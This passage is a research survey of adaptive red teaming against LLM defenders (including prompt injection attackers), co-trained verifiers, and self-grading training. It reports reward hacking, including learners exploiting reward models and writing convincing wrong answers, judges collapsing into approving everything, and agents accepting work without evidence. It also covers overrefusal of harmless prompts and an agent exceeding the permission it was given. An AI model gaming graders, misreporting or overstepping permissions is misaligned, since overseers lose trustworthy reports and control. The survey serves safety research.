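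Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that this advantage may not last. He measured how much the attacks on each topic varied, relative to the untrained attacker's. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a changing defender retained 89% of that variety, and one facing a frozen defender retained 50%. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. By then, more than 80% of the attacks in both runs began with the same four words.

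The attackers in this experiment earned reward only for success, and successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did. Each update therefore slightly narrowed the range of attacks, regardless of what the defender did. Tava ran each condition once and gave the defender only brief updates, so a defender that changed faster might have kept the attacks varied for longer. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), which trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, encourages variety more directly by lowering the attacker's reward when its attacks are too similar.

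OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. It specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses made it more flexible.

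In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained some defenders against self-play attackers and others against frozen ones. The self-play defenders improved faster and ended up more robust. But the frozen attackers were language models that had been instructed to attack but not trained to do it, so their lack of skill could explain much of the difference.

*DARWIN* (2026) separates skill from adaptation more clearly. It trains a guard model, which screens requests for harmful content, and compares several attackers on equal budgets. The guard caught 95.0% of harmful requests after training against an attacker that evolved in response to it, compared with 90.3% to 92.5% after training against fixed versions of the attacker, and 91.7% when the attacker kept evolving but received no information about the guard. Responding to the guard therefore improved training beyond what skill and novelty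 provided, cutting missed requests by at least a third relative to the other attackers.

This is partly because a defender soon runs out of things to learn from a fixed attacker. In *CoDeL* (2026), the success rate of a fixed set of prompt injections fell from 40% to under 5% in three rounds, and the defender learned little in later rounds. When the attacker evolved too, its success rate took ten rounds to fall from 29% to 3%. The decline was slower because the attacks were harder, so comparing the training curves would wrongly favor the defender trained against the fixed attacks.

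A fairer test freezes each finished defender and trains a new attacker against it. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) did this with detectors for online influence campaigns. In the worst case, new attackers evaded a statically trained detector 81% of the time. Co-evolution with one type of attacker reduced this only to 64%, because the detector had specialised in that type. A varied population of attackers lowered it to 37%, and the full method to 23%, so variety seems to matter at least as much as co-evolution.

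This kind of test also matters in deployment, because real attackers keep adapting after training ends. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard stopped a fixed attack nearly every time but failed about one time in three once the attacker could revise its attempts.

### Changed values or more refusals?

A defender that resists more attacks may have come to favour harmless outcomes, or it may only have learned to refuse more kinds of prompt. In the second case, it would turn down safe requests that resemble attacks, and it could still do harm in situations unlike the prompts it learned to refuse.

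Attack success rates alone can't distinguish a blanket habit of refusing from a finer judgement about which requests are harmful. Another defence that Liu and colleagues tested on Llama removed nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless prompts it answered on one benchmark fell from 92% to 0.4%. Their own method also made the model refuse too much when they removed its private reasoning step. Llama then answered only 53% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 94% when the step was included. The rewards for harm and refusal were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the model's opportunity to think about a request.

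The results with private reasoning suggest that self-play does more than add refusals. In the 14-billion-parameter model, refusals of disguised harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.1%, while successful attacks on the matching harmful prompts fell by 37 percentage points. Extra refusals explain some of this protection but can't explain most of it, unless the model has learned to recognise harmful requests by surface features that the harmless ones lack.

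Agents offer better evidence, because an agent that refuses the whole task has usually failed. OpenAI rewarded its defenders for resisting the injected instruction and finishing the user's original task. In *FORK* (2026), two rounds of updates to an agent's guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 51.0% to 32.7%, averaged over all versions of the attacker. The share of tasks the agent completed while under attack rose from 58.1% to 64.1%, so the agent did not simply stop working. These figures come from the training tasks, however, and don't show that the skill carries over to new ones.

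Other findings suggest that safety training often remains shallow. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. The model may still have had a broader preference against harm before the fine-tuning, which could have removed that too. *ClawSafety* (2026) argues that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents, and cites work in which models that refuse too much in conversation may still follow instructions injected into their tasks. A model with a general concern about harm would be unlikely to behave this way.

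*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects to measuring safety by refusals at all. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete one old folder, and the agent deletes the whole drive. The request was harmless and the agent complied, so a test that records only refusal and compliance would give it a perfect score. The safe behaviour was to do the task without exceeding what the user had allowed.

A more informative test changes what is permitted and keeps the rest of the task the same. An agent with a habit of refusing will keep refusing after the user grants permission, while one that has learned to respect the user's limits will go ahead. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained agents on tasks where breaking a stated rule could earn more reward, and gave them feedback on both success and safety. The agents adjusted their behaviour when the researchers widened their permissions, and this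 behaviour carried over to new tasks and wording. This is good evidence that the agents learned more than a habit of refusing, but the training used explicit rules and verifiable feedback, with no attacker.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) found that training models on examples of honesty or empathy also made them refuse more harmful requests, even though the examples did not come strictly from safety data. A rise in refusals could therefore reflect a change in values. But this finding doesn't show that rewarding refusals produces honesty or empathy, and the benchmarks for Self-RedTeam, which sort prompts into harmful and harmless, can't measure whether it does.

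## Verifiers trained alongside the model they grade

In mathematics and code, some researchers update the verifier while the learner trains. An attacker, by contrast, changes the learner's prompts, and the scoring rule can stay fixed. A rule-based verifier is hard to fool, but it often rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar format. A trained verifier handles varied formats better, but a learner can exploit its mistakes. Training the verifier alongside the learner is meant to keep that flexibility while preventing the exploits.

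### A maths solver and its reward model

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) began *Cooper* by measuring the mistakes of a rule-based checker called Math-Verify. On a test with 549 correct and 549 incorrect solutions, it accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. Its recall, the share of all correct solutions that it accepted, was only 63%. It rejected the other 204, often because it could not find the final answer in the format it expected. The high precision makes its acceptances reliable labels, but only 72% of its rejections were right.

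Their own reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the problem, the correct final answer and the learner's solution. It judged 89% of the test solutions correctly, compared with 80% for Math-Verify. Their training method, Cooper, updates both models in every step:

1. The learner writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the learner.
2. Cooper randomly picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts and uses it as the correct example.
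3. A language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts it, the language model tries again.
4. The reward model trains on the pair, using the Bradley–Terry loss to score the correct solution above the altered one.

The two solutions in a pair have much the same style, so the reward model can't tell them apart by neat layout or a confident tone and has to attend to the answer. But none of the wrong examples is an exploit that the learner found, so Cooper relies on attention to the answer to protect against exploits in general.

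Hong and colleagues trained two small learners on 10,000 problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |

The fixed reward model made both learners much worse than they were before training. Qwen's average across five benchmarks fell by about 25 points, to 29.2. The published average is 38.9, which would be a fall of 16 points, but it doesn't match the five scores behind it. Around step 120, the reward model's scores for Qwen jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, while Qwen's accuracy on MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, dropped from 58% to below 52%. In the co-trained run, the reward model's scores stayed around 0.5.

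The fixed reward model had access to the correct answer to every problem, but the learner still found ways to exploit it. The co-trained reward model had the same access, and it was also updated on a steady supply of new examples checked by Math-Verify. Its accuracy on the original test, the usual measure, stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout. That test probably contains few of the odd solutions that a learner writes once it starts to exploit a reward model, so it can't show whether a reward model will grade them correctly.

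The improvement over the rule-based checker is small. Hong and colleagues report a gain of 0.54 percentage points for Qwen, or about one more correct answer in every 185. Half of that gain comes from a single benchmark, Math Odyssey, on which Qwen gained 1.3 points and Llama gained nothing. The researchers averaged eight attempts at each problem, which reduces noise in the testing but doesn't remove chance differences between training runs. Before it collapsed, the fixed-model run reached about 58% on MATH500, as high as Cooper's final score, so a developer who stopped it in time might have lost very little.

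The rule-based checker was also a frozen trainer, and it caused no collapse. The direction of a verifier's errors may matter more than whether the verifier changes. Wrongly rejecting good answers makes the learner miss some rewards, but wrongly accepting bad ones gives it something to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter learner against seven deliberately degraded verifiers and found that those that err toward accepting answers get hacked.

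A learner also keeps improving for longer when its frozen judge is better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner peaked at step 200 when its judge agreed with a reference panel about 80% of the time. With a judge that agreed 92% of the time, the learner was still improving at the end of training, although some hacking remained.

Cooper uses an answer key and Math-Verify as its outside check. Hong and colleagues did not test Cooper without this check, but a reward model that decided for itself which examples were correct would probably entrench its mistakes, like the self-grading trainer in the worked example.

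### One model that solves and verifies

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single 4-billion-parameter model to write code and to judge it. For each problem, the model writes four programs, and a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model then compares programs in pairs and gives each one a score v between 0 and 1. With y as the test result, its reward for each score is:

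1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

The cut-off at 0.2 prevents what Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, in which the verifier gives every program a middling score. Without the cut-off, a score of 0.5 always earns a reward of 0.5, the same as a verifier that can't distinguish good code from bad would average by guessing 0 or 1. With the cut-off, a middling score earns nothing and guessing still averages 0.5, so training favors scores near 0 or 1. Once the verifier gives such scores, training can reward it for being right.

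In the other collapse, the model drifts into writing empty or obviously broken code. This can happen if training includes pairs in which both programs fail the tests. An empty program earns the model nothing as a coder, but it is so easy to judge that the same model earns nearly the full reward as a verifier for giving it a low score. Singh and colleagues therefore train the verifier only on pairs in which at least one program passes the tests, so a model that writes only empty programs earns no reward in either role.

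The tests labelled every program correctly in both kinds of collapse, so an outside check that guarantees correct labels doesn't ensure that the model will produce anything worth labelling.

Joint training produced a better coder than ordinary reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Both methods allowed eight outputs per problem in training, and the jointly trained model did better even though only half as many of its outputs were programs.

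However, the coder's reward during training always comes from the tests, which are frozen. The trained verifier only chooses among several programs after training. The better coding therefore shows that learning to judge code helps a model write it, but it is not evidence for an adaptive trainer.

In a separate comparison, Singh and colleagues trained one model to verify its own latest programs and another to verify programs the original model had written before training began. The first was better at picking out correct programs on all three benchmarks. A verifier seems to need practice on the kind of answers it will judge, much as the reward models in earlier experiments needed labels on the learner's newest answers.

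### Critics matched to the learner

Fiction and research reports can't be graded by running tests. For these tasks, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic that writes advice instead of giving a score. The learner writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the learner revises it. A frozen judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads all three texts and rewards the critic when the comment identifies a real weakness, the learner acts on the comment, and that aspect of the text improves. The learner is trained with DPO to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts.

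The reward depends on the learner's response because the same good advice helps some learners more than others. In preliminary tests, the judge rated larger critics' comments more highly, but the same learner improved hardly any more with them than with smaller critics' comments. When learners of different sizes received identical comments, the larger ones improved more.

On WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100, the 8-billion-parameter learner's score rose from 72.33 to 75.41 with advice from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained for this learner and then frozen raised the score to 75.96. Critics trained the same way for two smaller learners helped this learner less, raising its score to 74.62 and 75.08. Retraining the critic in each of three rounds, as the learner changed, gave the best result, 76.72.

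A frozen critic accounts for 3.6 of the 4.4 points gained, and adaptation for the other 0.8. Some of that 0.8 may not be due to changes in the critic, because the learner in the adaptive version trained on revisions of its latest drafts, while the learner with the frozen critic trained only on revisions of its original ones. The experiments on online feedback showed that new answers improve training even when the judge doesn't change. Three rounds with a frozen critic would have separated the two effects. Still, on 50 prompts, human readers preferred the adaptive version 36 times and the frozen one 5 times.

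The frozen judge is the outside check here, but it is weaker than an answer key because it can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best comment as the judge for 89.5% of prompts, so the rewards don't depend much on which model does the judging, though two models can share a bias. Kim and colleagues did not test the critic without a judge, but they did test it with a judge that saw less. The learner reached 75.18 when the judge rated only the comments and 75.63 when it compared only the drafts and revisions.

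### Verifiers that forget

A verifier that keeps up with the learner can get worse at grading what the learner used to do. The clearest cases involve a discriminator, a model that learns to tell the learner's answers from an expert's. The discriminator's score is the learner's reward, so the learner improves by making its answers harder to tell apart from the expert's. The expert answers serve as the outside check.

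Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) demonstrated the forgetting directly in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*. They trained a simulated running robot by this method and saved the discriminator every five rounds. They then used each saved discriminator to score behaviour from every stage of another robot's training, from clumsy to skilled. The early discriminators were good at recognising clumsy behaviour, but the final one gave it higher rewards than skilled behaviour. The final discriminator had spent its later training on a skilled learner, and its scores were reliable only for behaviour close to that learner's. This may also explain some of McKinney and colleagues' failures to train a new learner with a reward function that had worked for an old one.

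Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a formula that helps to explain why this happens. They trained small language models to imitate answers from GPT-5 Chat. For a given prompt, the ideal discriminator's score for an answer is:

log(teacher's probability of the answer / its probability in the comparison set) + a constant

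The verifier normally compares the teacher's answers with the learner's latest answers. Its score therefore measures how much more typical an answer is of the teacher than of the current learner, which is not the same as how good the answer is.

Suppose the teacher makes a certain mistake in 1% of its answers, and the learner used to make it in 20% but now makes it in 0.1%. The teacher is now ten times as likely as the learner to make the mistake, so the ideal discriminator scores an answer containing it about 2.3 points above an ordinary answer. If half the comparison set is old answers, the mistake appears in about 10% of the set, and the ideal discriminator scores an answer containing it about 2.4 points below an ordinary one.

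Ma and colleagues tested this remedy. They keep a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons between the teacher's answers and the learner's, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The learner still trains only on its new answers. Pooling old preference data helps reward models in a similar way. However, a discriminator trained on old mistakes is slightly wrong about the current learner. In the example, a perfect imitator would make the mistake 1% of the time, but the pool discourages the learner from making it that often.

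The pool raised the average scores of two learners, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by 1.0 to 2.0 points over training on new answers alone. A score of 50 means parity with a reference answer. Three judges scored both learners on four sets of prompts, and training with the pool scored higher in all 24 comparisons. In the one run that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once in 748 updates, compared with six times without the pool.

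These gains are modest but consistent. However, the pool holds only about the last 16 steps of training, so it helps only with short-term forgetting. It would not preserve a standard for the learner's earliest behaviour, which the running robot's discriminator had lost. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a longer memory, drawing half of each batch from recent answers and half from a random sample of all answers so far. It also counts the discriminator's score only when a verifier has passed the answer, so forgetting can't lead the discriminator to reward a wrong one.

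Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, likewise store every past answer to train their critic. Once the learner became good, a critic that saw one answer at a time could no longer tell whether an expert had written it, so its verdicts became guesses and training became unstable. They fixed this by showing the critic the expert's answer beside the learner's and letting it rate the two as tied. On an arithmetic puzzle, their learner did nearly as well as one trained with a true verifier.

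Storing old data doesn't always help. When Luo and colleagues changed the strength of gravity in four simulated tasks, a store of old behaviour made the learned reward agree with the true one more often in three tasks, but in the fourth, agreement fell from 63% to 33% of updates. Their own method averages the scores of discriminators saved throughout training, and with it agreement was at least 91% in all four tasks. The method also hides information about the physics from the discriminator, so the result can't be attributed to averaging alone.

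### Training without an answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on problems with no known answers. The model answers each problem many times, and training rewards the most common answer as if it were correct. This works only while that answer is usually right. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the share of correct rewards under this method fell to about 40% late in training, as the model gave the same wrong answers more and more often.

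Li and colleagues use the same model as both learner and verifier, and the verifier's role depends on how many of the 64 sampled answers agree. If at least 60% agree, the majority answer becomes the label and is also used to train the verifier. Between 40% and 60%, the majority answer becomes the label without involving the verifier. Below 40%, the verifier checks each of the top five answers eight times by substituting it back into the problem. The most common answer that passes more than half of its checks becomes the label. If none does, the learner skips the problem.

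The researchers froze the verifier to test whether it had to keep learning, and results fell on all five benchmarks. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter learner's results on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, alongside results from other kinds of training.

| Training | Correct at first attempt (%) | Correct at least once in 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 7.8 | 31.6 |
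| Majority vote alone | 3.3 | 17.6 |
| With frozen verifier | 9.8 | 28.8 |
| With updated verifier | 18.2 | 47.0 |
| With correct answers | 22.5 | 42.5 |

With a frozen verifier, the learner ended up little better than it started. Li and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch, since the learner kept improving while the verifier's error rate rose above 35%. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same network plays both roles, and the V1 results suggest that practice at verifying also makes a model better at solving. Freezing the verifier removes that practice, so the poor result can't be attributed only to an outdated verifier. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

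This is the only one of these methods with no outside check in training. The closest substitute is agreement among the model's own answers, which can be strong even when the answer is wrong. The verifier would then learn to accept that wrong answer, and nothing in training would stop it from loosening its standard further. In practice, about 80% of the rewards remained correct. Averaged over six benchmarks, the learner solved 42.5% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 45.6% for one trained on correct answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was twice as large (44.4% compared with 50.6%).

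A developer may not need correct labels for every answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking only some of the learner's answers and using the results to correct each training update. It proves that under certain conditions this reduces reward hacking and increases correctness, and the method did both in experiments on simple one-step decision problems.

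## Models that grade their own answers

The solver that Li and colleagues trained checked its own answers and performed fairly close to one trained with an answer key. Developers would like to use self-grading routinely because it requires neither labels nor a second model. The idea became well known in 2024 through *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on its own grades of its own answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes this as the first widely noted training loop in which both the answers and the reward signal could improve from round to round. Both can also get worse, or the grades can rise while the answers get worse.

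### Why a rising score is ambiguous

Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. When it grades its own answers, it accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. After some training, it accepts 72% overall. There are three possible reasons for the increase.

| What changed | True accuracy | Pass rate from the current judge | Pass rate from the original judge |
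|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Better answers | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| More lenient judge | 50% | 72% | 60% |
| More convincing errors | 50% | 72% | 72% |

The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts could rise from 30% to 54% because the judge has become more lenient. It could also rise because the learner writes more convincing wrong answers, even if the judge applies the same standard as before.

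The model's own pass rate is the same whether its answers have improved, its grading has become more lenient, or its errors have become more convincing. Regrading the answers with a saved copy of the original judge reveals leniency but not convincing errors, because the saved copy accepts those too. Only correct labels can distinguish these errors from real improvement.

### When the judge becomes more lenient

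*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied self-grading on prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a word to avoid, which simple software can check exactly. The researchers trained Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, on about 56,000 of these prompts. Another model had turned each prompt into a rubric of yes-or-no questions, and a verifier graded each response against it. The researchers used the software checks for testing, but trained with them only for comparison. Their main test was IFEval, a set of 541 similar prompts.

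When Command R7B acted as its own verifier without any safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

The reason lies in what training can change. The average reward is a sum over possible answers:

(probability that the model writes the answer) × (score that the verifier gives it)

Training a learner with a separate verifier changes only the probabilities of its answers, but when one network both answers and grades, each update also changes the scores. The reward can then rise because the model writes better answers or because it grades more leniently, and ordinary training does not favor the first. More lenient grading raises the scores of many answers at once. In the extreme case, which Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse, the verifier approves nearly every item on every checklist. All the answers to a prompt then earn the same reward, so the learner learns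 nothing from them.

Shared weights cause a second problem even before the verifier changes. A model is often most overconfident about the answers it writes most readily, so its grades are least reliable for the answers it sees most. Some models are also lenient from the start. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), one model solved problems and critiqued its own solutions. After fine-tuning on examples, it judged only 4% of its answers to be wrong, when 29% were. Adding a reward for the consistency of its critiques raised the share it judged wrong to 21%.

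Dash and colleagues describe the fall in IFEval scores as consistent with always-yes collapse. Their caution is appropriate, because a learner that had found wrong answers that convince the grader would also lose accuracy while its reward rose. Regrading the final answers with the original model would distinguish the two explanations.

They then added several safeguards. The verifier votes more than once on each checklist item to reduce noise. The model also trains as a verifier on examples with known labels, and on its own recent answers when the votes are clear. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes, and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. A penalty discourages yes votes on answers that failed the checklist overall, because those votes are the most likely to be wrong.

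| Verifier in training | Steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The learner itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1 |
| The learner, with labelled examples and a small penalty | 100 | 75.6 |
| The same, plus its own recent answers | 100 | 76.3 |
| The same, with eight votes per item instead of three | 100 | 77.0 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4 |
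| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0 |
| Rule-checking software | 200 | 87.2 |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of three points. But those runs lasted only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would keep working in a longer run. The labelled examples are also an outside check, so the stable version no longer relies entirely on its own judgement. A larger penalty gave a smaller gain, probably because it also suppressed deserved approvals.

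Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge neither helped nor hurt. This suggests that sharing weights caused the collapse and that a poor judge alone was not enough, although the run with the frozen copy was half as long. A developer with access to a stronger separate model would do much better to use it.

### When the judge already accepts the errors

A judge can be exploited without becoming more lenient. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. The model was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

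On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. By the end, about four-fifths of the answers the judge approved were wrong.

Zhou derives a limit on how large this gap can get. Let a be the learner's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then

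a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting the true accuracy a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Since f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. A judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers. With accuracy at 0.20, the limit is 0.80, and the measured gap was 0.735.

This limit follows from arithmetic alone, so it gives the worst case, which training may or may not reach. The limit also depends on accuracy. If a learner is right 95% of the time, the gap can be at most 0.05, but the limit rises if training makes its answers worse.

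To test whether training had made the judge more lenient, Zhou froze the original model and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a smaller set of 128 test questions, its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 0.65 to 0.89, though the number of wrong answers barely changed. In the same test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Most of the inflation therefore appeared even when the original model did the grading. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

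The starting figures help to explain why. The judge passed 72% of answers when only 21% were correct, so even if it passed every correct one, about 70% of the answers it passed were wrong. If the training questions were similar, most of DPO's preferred examples were errors that the original judge had passed. Training made the learner write more answers like these. The learner doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, because selecting the errors that pass has the same effect.

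Always-yes collapse fits Wang and colleagues' account of co-adaptation, since the judge's standard changes along with the learner. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the judge had a blind spot from the start, and the learner's answers shifted toward the errors it missed.

### Better judges, more judges and independent answers

To test other explanations, such as a fault in DPO, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for exactly matching the correct answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy then changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

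Stronger or more varied judges did not solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% after. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that had to be unanimous still accepted 65% on average over three seeds, and 55% in the seed with the mildest effect. Using the panel as the reward was worse. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a separate judge not used in training also became easier to fool.

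Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose each of three judges accepts an ordinary wrong answer half the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept it only one time in eight. But if a wrong answer is plausible enough that each judge accepts it 95% of the time, all three accept it 86% of the time, even if their mistakes are still independent. Training pushes answers towards this higher level of plausibility.

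Making the judge produce its own answer did help. On the 128-question set, a judge told to solve the problem before grading still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its answer first and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%, or about one wrong answer. The judge could see the learner's answer in both cases. Hiding that answer completely worked about as well.

The judge's own ability now limits how often it accepts wrong answers. If it answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, so answering independently would keep its false acceptances to 7% at most. The rate in the earlier test was 71.9%, so the learner's answer was influencing the judge.

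Zhou also trained learners with this kind of judge, which solved each problem without seeing the learner's answer. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three seeds, but the learners' accuracy stayed about the same.

It also requires a judge that can solve the problem. In a coding test, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each task. Committing to a solution first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64. Tasks without a single answer to match, such as essays, would need a different way of committing.

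### How much depends on suppressed reasoning

A 4-billion-parameter model from 2025 would normally get far more than 20% of grade-school maths problems right. Zhou held accuracy down on purpose by turning off the learner's reasoning mode and asking for a brief structured answer. The judge got 93% right when it had to solve the problems itself. So the remedy worked when the judge was much better at the problems than the learner, despite being the same model.

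When the learner could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 0.76 to 0.88, and the gap afterwards was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 0.89, the judge slightly understated accuracy. The headline figure therefore shows how bad self-grading can get when the questions are too hard for the model, not what happens in ordinary training.

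But hard tasks can put a model in that position without any artificial restriction. In the coding test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned freely and solved about 30% of the problems. When it wrote one program per problem and judged the results itself, the pass rate it gave was 0.20 above the true rate. When it chose the best of 16 programs, the gap grew to 0.59, while the chosen programs passed the hidden tests hardly more often. This happened without any training, so selection alone can exploit a judge.

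The outcome also varies between runs. Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B, again with accuracy near 0.24. In three of five seeds, the judge's pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no gain in accuracy, while the other two showed no inflation.

### Why approving without checking can pay

Leniency can also arise when the feedback is entirely accurate. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two AI agents that work side by side over ten episodes and check each other's work. The rule is to accept a partner's work only after reading its complete log. But the logs run to thousands of characters, and in the main setting the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule requires them to reject everything. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and they earn 10 points for each one that did.

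Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p. Accepting without evidence earns 10 points with probability p, so its expected value is 10p. Rejecting earns 10 points only if the work is wrong, so its expected value is 10(1 − p). Accepting pays more when

10p > 10(1 − p), which means p > 1/2

The agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so blind acceptance earned 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earned 1.3. This can happen without anyone rewarding dishonesty, because the feedback measures whether a verdict was right, not whether the agent had grounds for it.

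In tests with Qwen3.6-27B, neither agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but over all ten episodes, both did so 65% of the time. The model's weights did not change during these episodes, but the agents kept notes. After being told that a rejection had been wrong, they often wrote that they should interpret the rule more loosely.

An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. If a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and accepting bad work costs a further λ, blind acceptance still pays whenever

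λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The better the agents are at their work, the harsher the penalty needs to be. It has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99.

Luo, Fu and colleagues based the training reward on evidence instead. Without the full log, accepting earns −1 and rejecting earns 0, whether or not the work is correct. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Software compares the messages with the log, so the agents must send the full log to meet this condition. After 192 training interactions, both agents accepted without evidence 1% of the time, down from 65%, and task success barely changed (87.0% before and 86.5% after). When a full log arrived, the trained agents accepted as often as before, so they had not simply learned to reject.

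The same arithmetic applies to a model that trains as a verifier on its own answers. If 87% of the answers are correct, a verifier that always says yes is right 87% of the time. High accuracy therefore encourages the model to approve answers without checking them. Zhou's limit shows that approval can mislead more when accuracy is low, so a very accurate model is safer, but only because its unchecked approvals are usually right.

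The incentive does not fully determine what a model does. In the same game, both agents accepted without evidence in only 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B, which solved 86% of its tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 91.5%, they did so in 82% of episodes.

### Where self-grading has worked

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested self-grading on the same maths problems that Zhou used. Their learner, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote out a full solution. The same model, with its latest weights, then answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a learner trained with the correct answers. Grading with a frozen copy of the original model worked about as well.

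The model probably knew how to solve most of these problems already, since accuracy rose so quickly. If so, training only had to get it to use that ability, and its own judgement was good enough for that. Zhou's learner could not improve this way because its answer format kept it from working the problems out.

When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". While accuracy was above 90%, the reward could exceed it by less than 0.10, but that limit no longer held as the answers got worse. Adding three frozen judges from other families made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

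Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also found that self-grading could match an exact check, this time with a frozen judge. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, the learner improved by about 20%, as much as it did with the exact check. With the other three, it learned to get wrong solutions accepted.

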